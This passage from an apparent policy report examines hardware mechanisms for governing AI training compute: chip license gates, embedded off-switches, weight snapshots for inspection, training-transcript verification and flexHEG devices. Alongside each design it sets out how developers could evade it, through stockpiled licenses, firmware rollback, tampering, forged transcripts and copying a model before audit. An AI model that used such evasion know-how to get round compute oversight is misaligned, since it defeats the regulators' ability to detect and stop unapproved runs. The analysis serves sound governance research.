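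Slowing the chip would do less damage than stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown also stops work unrelated to AI. They simulated partial limits on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, running language models. Shrinking a shared memory cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of reading a prompt by up to 80 percent but barely affected the speed of writing the answer. A chip can therefore slow some kinds of arithmetic more than others. But training relies on large matrix multiplications much like those used to read prompts, so this limit would probably slow training too.

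The developer could also declare the job in advance. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which concerns AI agents already in use, proposes a signed license that names a model and sets a computing budget, a time window and a policy. This looks much more like a permit, but naming the model restricts nothing unless the chip can check which model it is working on. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, suggests that future licenses might allow only specified model weights or approved workloads. A license tied to specified weights would suit a finished model better than a training run, which changes the weights at every step.

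For now, the regulator would have to issue licenses based on paperwork in which a developer lists the chips it plans to use for each run. Petrie's license application could ask for the chips' purpose and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making renewal depend on whether the chips report their activity. The regulator could then use the reports to find an unapproved run and the gate to stop it quickly.

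### Choosing the size of a license

How quickly the regulator could stop a run depends on how much computation each license allows. The table uses the same 10^26 run on 29,000 chips. The last column shows how much more computation the cluster could do if the regulator stopped issuing licenses just after every chip had renewed, assuming the developer had no spares.

| Life of a license | Clock cycles | Licenses for the whole run | Computation possible after renewals stop |
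|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6.1 × 10^12 | 69 million | 4 × 10^22 (0.04% of the run) |
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 2.9 million | 10^24 (1%) |
| 6.8 days | 10^15 | 425,000 | 6.8 × 10^24 (7%) |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10^15 | 96,000 | 3 × 10^25 (30%) |

With one-day licenses, the regulator could stop the run within a day, but a day-long outage of the licensing service would stop it too. With 6.8-day licenses and renewals spread evenly over time, a two-day outage would halt about 29 percent of the chips, and the developer would have to restart on a smaller cluster or wait.

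A developer could guard against a refusal by keeping one spare license for each chip. That would double the amount of computation the regulator could not stop, to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold. Fifteen spares per chip would be enough for the whole run. Because the 2024 license has no expiry date, the developer could keep the spares indefinitely and use them after the regulator refused to issue more.

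Petrie suggests that before issuing new licenses, regulators could ask for signed evidence from the chips that the old licenses had been used. Licenses could instead have an expiry date, but the chip would then need a secure clock, because otherwise the owner could set the date back.

The chip's limited memory is another reason to make licenses large. Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses for recording the licenses it has used. If each license lasted 6.8 days, a chip would use 268 of them in five years. With only 100 free fuses, each license would have to last at least 18 days, which is too long for the regulator to stop a run within a week.

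For a developer that mostly obeys the law, licenses of about a week with one spare seem a reasonable compromise. The developer would be safe from short outages, and the regulator could stop most of a 100-day run if it discovered a violation early. A regulator that feared a sudden disaster would want much smaller licenses and have to run a much more reliable licensing service.

### Power cuts and sites without a network

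In Petrie's design, a chip has no protected memory for its running balance, so it loses the rest of its current license when it powers off. With 6.8-day licenses, a power cut at a random moment would waste about 3.4 days of allowance on each chip.

Individual chip failures would waste little of the licensed computing. If chips failed at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 29,000 would have about 1,400 failures in 100 days. Even if every failure meant switching off a chip, the developer would lose only about 700 licenses' worth of computing out of 425,000. A site-wide power cut would waste about 3.4 percent of the run's total allowance, and all 29,000 chips would need new licenses before work could resume. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, each day of waiting would cost $1.25 million.

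The regulator could easily replace the lost allowance, but it would need to know how much each chip had lost. A record that a chip had started a license would not show whether it had used one day of it or six. If the regulator relied on the developer's word, the developer could claim a power cut and receive replacements for licenses it had used in full. Regular signed meter readings would show how much each chip had used, so the gate needs a log here too.

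Military and other sensitive data centers are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, but their chips could still be licensed. The owner could collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator from another computer and carry the licenses in on a storage device. The networking company Cisco already licenses offline equipment in a similar way, with customers copying codes by hand between the product and Cisco's website. For more than about 30 devices, Cisco recommends a license server on the customer's premises, which a cluster of 29,000 chips would need.

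The arrangement is safest when the chips have secure memory for recording used licenses, because their identity numbers never change and data then has to travel only inward. If a chip lacks such memory, Petrie suggests that it create a new request containing random data each time it starts up. The regulator would sign a reply that worked only for that request. This would prevent licenses from being reused, but after a power cut at an air-gapped site, someone would have to carry requests out and replies back in before any chip could start.

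### Weaknesses of a gate in firmware

Most of the weaknesses Petrie lists fall into a few classes. An attacker could replace the firmware or return to an older version without the gate, reuse licenses, tamper with the meter, or disable the part that halts the chip. An attacker could also steal the regulator's signing key, or use a stolen manufacturer's key to make altered firmware look genuine.

Secure boot and rollback protection, which blocks old firmware versions, protect fairly well against the firmware attacks. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 has both. But if the manufacturer released a flawed version, anyone who avoided the next update could keep exploiting the flaw. Owners of chips already in service would also have to install the update that adds the gate. Petrie suggests requiring that update by law if possible, or otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or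 of easy approval for future chip purchases.

Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Petrie argues that they may need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An attack that took a day of skilled work per chip would be impractical for a cluster of 29,000 chips, whereas a software flaw could unlock all of them at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes firmware licensing as very unlikely to withstand attacks by a government, though it might be effective with security cameras or other ways to detect tampering.

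Some defenses would make lockout more likely. Petrie suggests that the chip compare several meter readings and discard the rest of its allowance if they disagree. An honest developer with a faulty sensor would lose the allowance too.

### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's second design replaces the single check in firmware with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout the chip. Each block controls something the chip needs to work properly, such as a switch that routes data. The block generates a random number and sends it to the license issuer, usually through the chip's owner. It then checks the signed reply against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, adds to its allowance of operations. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block performs. When it reaches zero, that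 part of the chip stops.

The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie estimates that the whole block needs under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent.

This makes physical attacks much harder. An attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism on each chip in the firmware design, but here would have to disable thousands of security blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The chip also stores no secret that an attacker could read. Petrie would mix in other kinds of blocks, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical discovery could not unlock the whole chip. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking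 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a national government is a more ambitious goal.

Stockpiling licenses also becomes harder, because each license is tied to one random number. An owner could still request several renewals early, but the allowance would disappear the next time the chip powered off.

The extra security makes licensing harder to administer. If each of 10,000 blocks needed its own signed reply, the 10^26 run would use about 4.3 billion licenses of 6.8 days each, or almost 500 a second. Officials could review almost none of them, so the service would have to be automatic. After a power cut, stored licenses would be useless, and every chip would need new replies before it could work. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days to allow for network failures, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but a cluster that lost power would still have to wait for new replies.

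Air-gapped sites would also have to send random numbers out regularly. Petrie estimates the output at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that it may raise fears of leaks. At 16 bytes per block, that figure fits a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes at every renewal, and a cluster of 29,000 such chips would send 4.6 gigabytes. That is less than 1 percent of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but a security officer could not tell random numbers from encrypted secrets.

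More blocks also mean more places where a fault can occur. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the run, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop a fault, or 290 chips in the cluster. Petrie argues that chipmakers can control this risk as they do for a chip's many other circuits. Factory tests would find many defects before sale, but a block that failed later would still lock out a user with a valid permit.

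Like the firmware gate, each security block counts its own operations and cannot detect which model they are for. Petrie suggests that the blocks could also sign records of the computations they had allowed, which would make the off-switch a logging device as well.

None of this is close to deployment. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware gate could be ready within a year and a stronger hardware version in two to four years. In April 2026, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among mechanisms without working prototypes. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Senate may add three chip bills to its annual defense bill, including the Chip Security Act, which would not require a license gate.

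## Weight snapshots: chips that record training for inspectors

A license gate cannot distinguish an unapproved training run from the ordinary running of a model for customers. To tell them apart, a regulator needs evidence of which model each chip was working on. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally copy part of the model from their memory, so that inspectors could use the copies to work out what the developer had trained. (Chinchilla is a language model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train.)

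### From the chip to the inspector

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide its parameters, or weights, among many chips. Each chip holds one part, called a shard, which changes at every training step. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause training, copy the shard to the developer's storage and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

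The chip could keep the hashes in memory that only its firmware can write to. At one snapshot every ten days, five years of 32-byte hashes would fill less than 6 kilobytes. Alternatively, Shavit suggests, the chip could sign each hash, send it to a server the regulator trusts and wait for an acknowledgment before resuming work. Unlike on-chip storage, this method would make the chip fail closed, stopping at its next snapshot if it couldn't reach the server. In a cluster the size of Meta's, with 16,384 chips, some chip would take a snapshot about every 53 seconds. Because the chips train in step, a server outage could halt the whole run within about a minute, much sooner than a lapse in week-long licenses would.

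A hash alone doesn't show how a model was trained, so the developer must also keep a training transcript. This contains the run's settings and random seed, the training data in order, and periodic copies of the full model, called checkpoints. If the transcript is genuine, repeating the recorded steps from a checkpoint should reproduce the shard that the chip saved. The regulator can then use the transcript to calculate how much computation the training used and check whether the run followed other rules, such as a ban on certain training data.

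Inspectors would choose chips at random and either visit them or have the developer ship them to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, compare its hashes with those the developer had reported, and look for physical tampering. Shavit thinks remote reports may be enough to deter most developers. Physical inspections are for determined cheats, who can defeat a chip's security with unlimited access but will usually leave visible damage.

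Random selection works only if the regulator knows which chips exist. Shavit would have governments register chips at the factory, track them to their first owner and update the register after each resale or loss. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips. The inspections would also check the register's accuracy, since an owner that had secretly sold a chip could not present it to inspectors.

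### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect in each period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m ÷ T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | About 5 |
| p | Desired chance of finding at least one chip with evidence | 0.9 |
| H | Operations in the run the regulator wants to catch | 1.27 × 10^26 |
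| a | Operations one chip can do in a day at its peak rate | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Length of an inspection period in days | 30 |

The run needs 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 H100s for a year, which is 4.03 percent of the developer's stock. A chip has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one snapshot in 30 days (1 − e^−3). Each inspected chip therefore has a 3.8 percent chance of providing evidence, and inspecting about 59 chips reduces the chance of missing the run to 10 percent. That is about five chips a month over the year, close to the 60 a year in Shavit's table.

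These figures assume that every chip runs at its peak rate. At 40 percent utilization, the developer would need about 10,000 chips for the same run, and the regulator could find one of them with about 23 inspections. Using fewer chips for longer does not help the developer much, because inspectors get more chances to find each one. Shavit calculates that even a run 100 times longer would lower the probability of detection by less than 5 percent.

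The table shows how many inspections are needed each year for other training runs and chip stocks, with the same snapshot rate and 90 percent target. A dash means the owner has too few chips to finish the run in a year.

| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
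| 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

The number of inspections needed depends almost entirely on how many such runs the stock could complete in a year. At peak rate, 100,000 H100s could complete about 25 runs of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, or about 10,000 runs the size of GPT-3. To catch a GPT-3-sized run, inspectors would have to examine almost a quarter of the stock every year. The method is therefore practical for thresholds near the size of the largest current runs but very expensive for low ones.

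Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor the whole world for training runs of about 10^25 operations. If the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 of them a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. A threshold of 10^26 operations would require about a tenth as many inspectors, though the number would rise in proportion to the world's computing capacity.

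### What the guarantee covers

The 90 percent figure applies to runs of at least twice H. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there and stayed within the law. Only later snapshots do, and a run that barely exceeds H produces few of them. In the example, a run that stopped 20 percent above H would have only about a 37 percent chance of being discovered by the time it ended. The regulator could detect runs just over the legal threshold more reliably by setting H to half that threshold, but this would roughly double the number of inspections.

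If a training run is large enough, inspectors should find the evidence within one inspection period after training ends, which is about a month in the example. The hashes stay on the chips, so inspectors could still catch a developer later if it escaped the first inspections.

Inspectors can also catch a run before it finishes if they set a lower target and check chips continually. Suppose the company with 100,000 H100s secretly uses 29,000 of them for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, and the regulator investigates any undeclared run above a quarter of that size. The run would pass that mark on day 25, and by day 60, 97 percent of the 29,000 chips would have saved a snapshot after day 25. If inspectors checked just eight of the company's chips on day 60, they would have a 93 percent chance of finding at least one such snapshot, with 40 days of training left. The run would still be below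 the threshold, so the snapshot would not prove a violation, but the regulator could ask the company how large a run it planned and order it to stop if it had no permit.

### What snapshots cost the developer

If the rest of the cluster has to wait during each snapshot, a one-second pause every 53 seconds would waste 1.9 percent of the time on a cluster like Meta's, and a tenth of a second would waste 0.2 percent. The regulator could also reduce the waste by accepting fewer snapshots and inspecting more chips. Cutting the snapshot rate from 0.1 to 0.03 a day would remove 70 percent of the pauses but require about 95 inspections a year in the example, up from 59. That seems a good trade, since inspecting one chip costs far less than stopping thousands.

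The transcripts are a larger burden. One checkpoint of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. If the developer saved one every day for 67 days, it would have to store 54 terabytes. To repeat one day of training, an inspector would need 16,384 chip-days, which is more than two weeks on a 1,000-chip inspection cluster. With hourly checkpoints, the inspector could repeat an interval in about 16 hours, but the developer would have to store 1.3 petabytes.

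Developers must keep a transcript for every run that might appear in a sample, including small runs, because without it an inspector cannot tell whether a shard came from a large run or a small one.

### Proving that a transcript is authentic

A developer that had broken the rule might try to explain away an incriminating snapshot by claiming that the saved weights were the random starting point of a new model, or by presenting one long run as several short ones. Shavit would block both by requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that inspectors could recreate the starting point. Under laws that count later training, a run could instead start from an earlier model with its own verified transcript. This would give the regulator the running total that meters on separate chips cannot supply.

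This method builds on proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 as a way to prove ownership of a model. The inspector picks pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close enough to the second checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to fool it. A regulator's problem is even harder, because the developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on training.

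*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents tests that require less computation. One uses the fact that a model temporarily fits its most recent training data unusually well. If a checkpoint lacks this effect for the data that the developer lists just before it, something is wrong. Another test derives the random seed from the training data, so changing a single item would change the starting weights and the order of all the data. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, the tests exposed transcripts that joined two runs, included invented checkpoints or left out data. The tests added about 1.3 percent to the computation for the original run.

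The memory test cannot detect extra training data that the developer never mentions, because the inspector does not know what to look for. Repeating part of the training can reveal the addition, but only if the inspector picks the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would escape detection. Their seed method also fails for reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of its own training data during the run. This gap matters more now that developers put more computation into reinforcement learning.

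*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) came closer to solving the problem of hidden data. Its software makes a signed record of every update to the model, including a hash of the data and a compact summary of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random sample of updates as a check. If 1 percent are sampled, 300 false updates would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failed check. The software reliably detected added, removed and substituted data at the levels that matter for deliberately poisoning a model.

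On a model with 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19 percent. The same overhead on Meta's run would add almost 13 days and, at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, about $9 million. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. A regulator should not rely on this assumption when a developer is determined to cheat, but protected firmware on the chip could replace the program.

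Much of this research addresses developers who claim to have done more training than they did. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a test for someone who skips part of the training and fills the gap with copies of earlier snapshots. It compares each snapshot with the one taken exactly one pass through the data earlier, because honest training never produces the same snapshot twice. A developer evading a compute threshold has the opposite motive, to make a large run look small. But a regulator enforcing a threshold needs to detect only large amounts of missing computation, while a client worried about sabotage needs a nearly perfect record, because a few poisoned examples can plant a hidden behavior in a model.

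### Small differences on a rerun

Even an honest rerun of the training may not match the original exactly. Computers round nearly every result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. AI chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. Over many training steps, these differences grow into noticeably different models. If inspectors allow for such differences, forgery becomes somewhat easier.

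One solution is to make the rerun exact. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by having the developer train with extra digits of precision, round the results and record which way it rounded in close cases. An auditor with a different chip can then copy those choices and get an identical model. If the two results differ, a step-by-step search through their hashes finds the first disagreement. The method worked on three types of Nvidia chip, but the largest model tested had only 117 million parameters, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

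Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every sum in the training of a model with 1.6 billion parameters, so anyone who repeats any step on a single Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer gets the same bits. The team published all the data and code, which a commercial developer would not do, but the arithmetic would work equally well in a confidential inspection.

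Exact repetition is easier if the inspector uses the same type of chip as the developer. *DASH* (2026) describes exactly repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry, because engineers also need to reproduce faults. Repeatability can slow attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, by up to 37.9 percent, though the method in *DASH* recovers some of the loss. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the slowdown for training as a whole at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But they found that the available settings for exact repetition cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits single calculations among several chips.

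Another solution is to measure how much honest reruns differ and set a tolerance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, on ten types of chip. Their test caught every attack they tried and added 14.3 percent to the computation. When they reused a tolerance under new conditions, honest work failed 0.055 percent of the time on average and 1.1 percent in the worst case. If an audit checked 20 intervals at the worst-case rate, an honest developer would have about a 20 percent chance of failing at least one. The regulator should therefore treat a failed check as a reason to repeat the test, not as proof of cheating. A logging chip allows time for this because the developer's work continues in the meantime.

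Reinforcement learning is also becoming easier to repeat. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), one software project made a model's answers independent of how many requests the chip was handling, which slowed the model by about 34 percent. The project then extended the method to reinforcement learning. An inspector could repeat such a run exactly, but the developer still would not know all the data in advance, so it could not commit to the data at the start as Choi and colleagues require.

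### Other work and exempt chips

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit had no straightforward way to identify such jobs. Running a finished model for customers is easier to check, because the chip should hold the same weights in every snapshot, whereas training changes them between snapshots.

Inspectors could also regenerate some of the model's answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that outputs were identical when the chip model, software, number format and division of work were the same, with no special settings needed. A developer that recorded those conditions could prove that a sample of answers from its ordinary service was genuine.

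In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers list their computing jobs and inspectors repeat some of them. Inspectors would also use power meters or other sensors to check whether the listed jobs accounted for all the computation in the data center. Any unexplained computation might be a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues expect both built-in and external devices to remain vulnerable to evasion until there is much more research and testing, but they point out that whistleblower programs and staff interviews need no new technology.

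Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt, including those used for unrelated work, education and small research projects, and the guarantee does not cover these chips. At 40 percent utilization, about 7,900 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year, so exempting 8 percent of a 100,000-chip stock could hide one. A limit of 1,000 exempt chips per owner would be much safer, unless several owners pooled them.

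Chips bought before the rule are a similar problem. Hundreds of thousands were already in use by 2023, and many lacked the necessary security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* still considers weight logging on existing chips probably worth attempting, with medium feasibility and a timescale of one to five years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specially designed verification chips to take six to ten years, but they mean chips that rival governments would trust. A domestic regulator dealing with a cooperative company could probably start sooner with ordinary security features.

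### Keeping the model secret

A full transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Shavit would therefore give the regulator only hashes at first. For an inspection, the developer would load the real files onto a neutral cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster would confirm that the files matched the hashes, repeat the selected training and report only whether the developer had passed. Both sides would have to trust the cluster, and it would need chips compatible with the developer's. The developer would also keep many more copies of its model than it otherwise might, and would have to protect each one from theft.

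With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove mathematically that a training step followed the declared method without showing anyone the files or revealing anything else. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker's team reported that proving a whole training run this way would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre's team would instead have the developer commit to hashes throughout the run and prove only the steps that an auditor picked at random. Devices on the network would record the traffic between machines so that the developer could not invent a run.

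They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to training costs, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. For a $100 million run like Llama's, that is $2 million to $10 million. Nobody has built the full system, and the team expects a deployable version to take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word. Several leading models are mixture-of-experts models, so the neutral cluster is the more realistic option for now.

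### Copying the model before the audit

The main objection to any logging scheme is that a developer can finish a forbidden model and copy it before inspectors arrive. Shavit concedes that nobody could detect the copying and that the copies could run on consumer hardware. Curtis and Wyckoff raise the same weakness in a summary of the proposal. Faster audits would not solve the problem, because an 810-gigabyte model takes about 11 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Rolling inspection helps more, because it can interrupt the run while the model is still less capable.

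Shavit replies that the scheme is designed against a "covert adversary", someone who will break the rule only if they can still appear to comply. Such a developer will not start a run that they expect inspectors to find. Refusing to show the chips or transcripts would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

This describes most commercial developers reasonably well. A company would gain little from a copy hidden on a private server if it could never sell access to it. The reply fails for a government that wants the model for its own use, or for a company so close to a decisive lead that it would accept any penalty. Deterrence also depends on the size of the penalties and on reliable evidence, which requires protecting the keys that sign it.

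### A log of totals only

A much simpler chip could record how many operations it had done each day but nothing about the model. It would not need to pause for snapshots, and the developer would not have to keep transcripts or expose its weights. For rented chips, inspectors could check the counts against the cloud provider's records.

For a company that owns few chips, operation totals might be enough. If all its chips together had done fewer than 10^26 operations since it bought them, no training run on those chips alone could have crossed that threshold. The company might still have rented more chips elsewhere or added training to a model that someone else started, so the regulator would need to ask about both.

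A large owner's totals would have the same weakness as the meter in a license gate, because they would not show what the chips had worked on. But to hide a 100-day run of 10^26 operations, the company with 100,000 H100s would have to claim that 29 percent of its computing had gone to service it never provided. An inspector could compare that claim with customer bills and the number of requests the company had answered. This might expose a careless company, but one with large internal projects could explain the difference more easily.

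A regulator could therefore require totals from everyone and snapshots only from owners with enough chips to hide a run above the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations in a year, that would mean owners of more than about 7,900 H100s or the equivalent. Most small companies and universities would never have to keep a transcript.

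## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: logging and gating in one device

One device could keep a log, enforce a gate or do both, depending on its software. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding such a device, called a flexHEG, to powerful AI chips. The idea came from co-author David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which commissioned a three-part study that appeared in April 2025. The designers mainly had treaties between rival governments in mind, so parts of the proposal are more elaborate than a domestic regulator would need.

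A flexHEG would fix the main fault of ordinary license gates, because it could count the operations used to train each model instead of those run on each chip. It would also create a new risk for owners, since a company that agreed to logging might later find that an update had turned the device into a gate.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The guarantee processor is a small separate computer that monitors the data and instructions entering and leaving the AI chip. A secure enclosure protects the processor, the chip and the chip's memory from tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the whole design so that outsiders could check it for hidden functions.

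*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests putting the guarantee processor in the network interface controller, which connects chips to the rest of the cluster. Companies other than the chipmaker can supply this part, as Amazon already does for its own data centers. Because data has to pass through it, the processor could hold data back as well as monitor it, while a power meter beside the data path could only take measurements. Petrie and Aarne call a processor in this position an interlock.

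A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a log that inspectors can check, but a gate has to disable the chip during a break-in, or the owner could remove the gate and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne's options for disabling the chip include a destructive burst of voltage, tiny antifuses spread through the chip, and nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn the circuits.

False alarms would therefore do much more damage with a gate. At one false alarm per million chip-days, a cluster of 29,000 chips would lose about three working chips during a 100-day run. Repairs would also be awkward, since technicians could not open an enclosure without setting off the alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare chips inside so the group can keep working after a few chips fail.

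### One limit written four ways

Petrie and colleagues distinguish verification, where the owner uses the device to support a claim about past work, from rules, where the device refuses disallowed work. They also describe licenses and binding commitments, which are rules that owners impose on themselves for a fixed time. The table applies each to a law that requires a permit above 10^26 operations.

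| Form | What the device does | If a run reaches 10^26 without a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Counts the operations behind each model and signs the result | Training continues, but the developer can no longer prove that the model is under the limit |
| Fixed rule | Blocks any step that would take a model's total above 10^26 | Training stops until the approvers change the rule |
| License | Blocks the same step unless it has a license for that run | Training stops until the regulator signs a license |
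| Binding commitment | Applies the fixed rule for a period the owner chose, such as a year | Training stops, and the owner cannot lift the rule early |

The fixed rule applies to everyone, so an official could not easily use it against one company. A license allows exceptions but lets whoever signs it decide who gets them. A binding commitment might suit a developer that plans no larger run and would accept a temporary limit in return for fewer inspections.

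Verification is also easier to program than a rule enforced by the chip. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues pointed out that a developer can arrange its work so that compliance is easy to prove, whereas an enforced rule requires software that can judge any future job. Writing that software is manageable for a rule based on a count of operations, but much harder for a ban on dangerous models, because nobody can yet define "dangerous" precisely enough for a chip to check.

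*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo setting out the original aims, predicted that chips would check compliance so reliably that governments would not need chip registries or inspections. By 2025 the designers, Petrie and colleagues, had concluded that early versions would need both registries and inspections.

For treaties, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer another argument for verification. In their model, a government keeps to an agreement as long as

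W × (1 − c) × p < 1

Here W is the value of winning an AI race relative to keeping the agreement, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins. If W is 1.5 and c is 10 percent, the agreement holds while p is below 74 percent. A government that secretly defeated its own gates would be racing against rivals whose chips were still gated, which would raise p. Under verification, the rivals could respond as soon as they detected the cheating. The argument is weaker for companies in one country, where honest competitors would still have to obey the law in either case.

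### Counting the operations behind a model

Petrie and Aarne detail how receipts could travel with results from chip to chip. Each receipt lists the chips that have contributed to the data and the number of operations each has done. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already listed, keeps the higher count. The sum of these counts is the model's total number of operations.

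Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed only a single total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A gets the correct total of 3,000. The list is short enough to send often, at about 30 megabytes for a million chips and less than one megabyte for 29,000.

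With such a count, a company with 100,000 H100s could no longer hide a training run among its customers' jobs, and a gate could stop that run without stopping the other jobs. The signed list could also accompany a finished model, so that the count would resume if someone trained the model further on other flexHEG chips.

The count is an upper limit because it includes all the work a chip has done since its last restart, any of which might have influenced the result. A developer must therefore restart its chips before each new job. If it forgot after 60 days of other work at the same rate, the new model's count would start at 6 × 10^25, and a gate would stop a 100-day run on day 40. With a log, the developer could explain the mistake while training continued.

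A dishonest developer might export a half-trained model and bring it back disguised as training data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor examine outside data, or make the developer wait about three months before using it. A developer limited to 10^26 operations at a time would then need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. The wait would also inconvenience honest developers, particularly those whose reinforcement learning uses fresh data from customers or outside tools.

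The method could also miss networks that a developer trains separately and later uses together. Five networks trained with 5 × 10^25 operations each would all be under the limit, although their total would be 2.5 × 10^26. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues expected such a system to perform worse than a single large network. They suggested that developers report basic facts about every run so that a regulator could look for many similar runs at the same time.

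### Reduced operation when a license expires

When its license expires, a flexHEG could revert to a baseline ruleset, which sets out the work an owner may always do. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset might allow any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and programs that an authority had permanently approved, such as a well-tested model or a common scientific simulation.

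If the licensing service failed for two days and every chip stopped, a university with 1,000 H100s would lose about $86,000 of computing time at the rental price Heim and Koessler assume, and a hospital might lose the system that helps its doctors read scans. If the baseline instead allowed clusters of 1,000 chips, both could carry on as usual. The developer with 29,000 chips would have to pause its large training run, but it could divide the chips into 29 clusters and keep serving customers.

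The regulator would give up little by allowing this, since 1,000 H100s need about eight years to perform 10^26 operations, or three at their peak rate. For a threshold of 10^25, the limit would have to be closer to 100 chips, because 1,000 chips could reach the threshold in less than ten months.

A baseline would do little to help shut down a dangerous model that already existed. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so a cluster of 1,000 could run about 60 copies. A government that wanted a kill switch would need a separate rule.

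### What a hospital or university would need

A list of approved programs might be enough for a hospital that used only standard models, but it would fail once the hospital adapted a model to its own patients. A university writes new programs all the time. Permission to run any program on a small cluster would suit both better.

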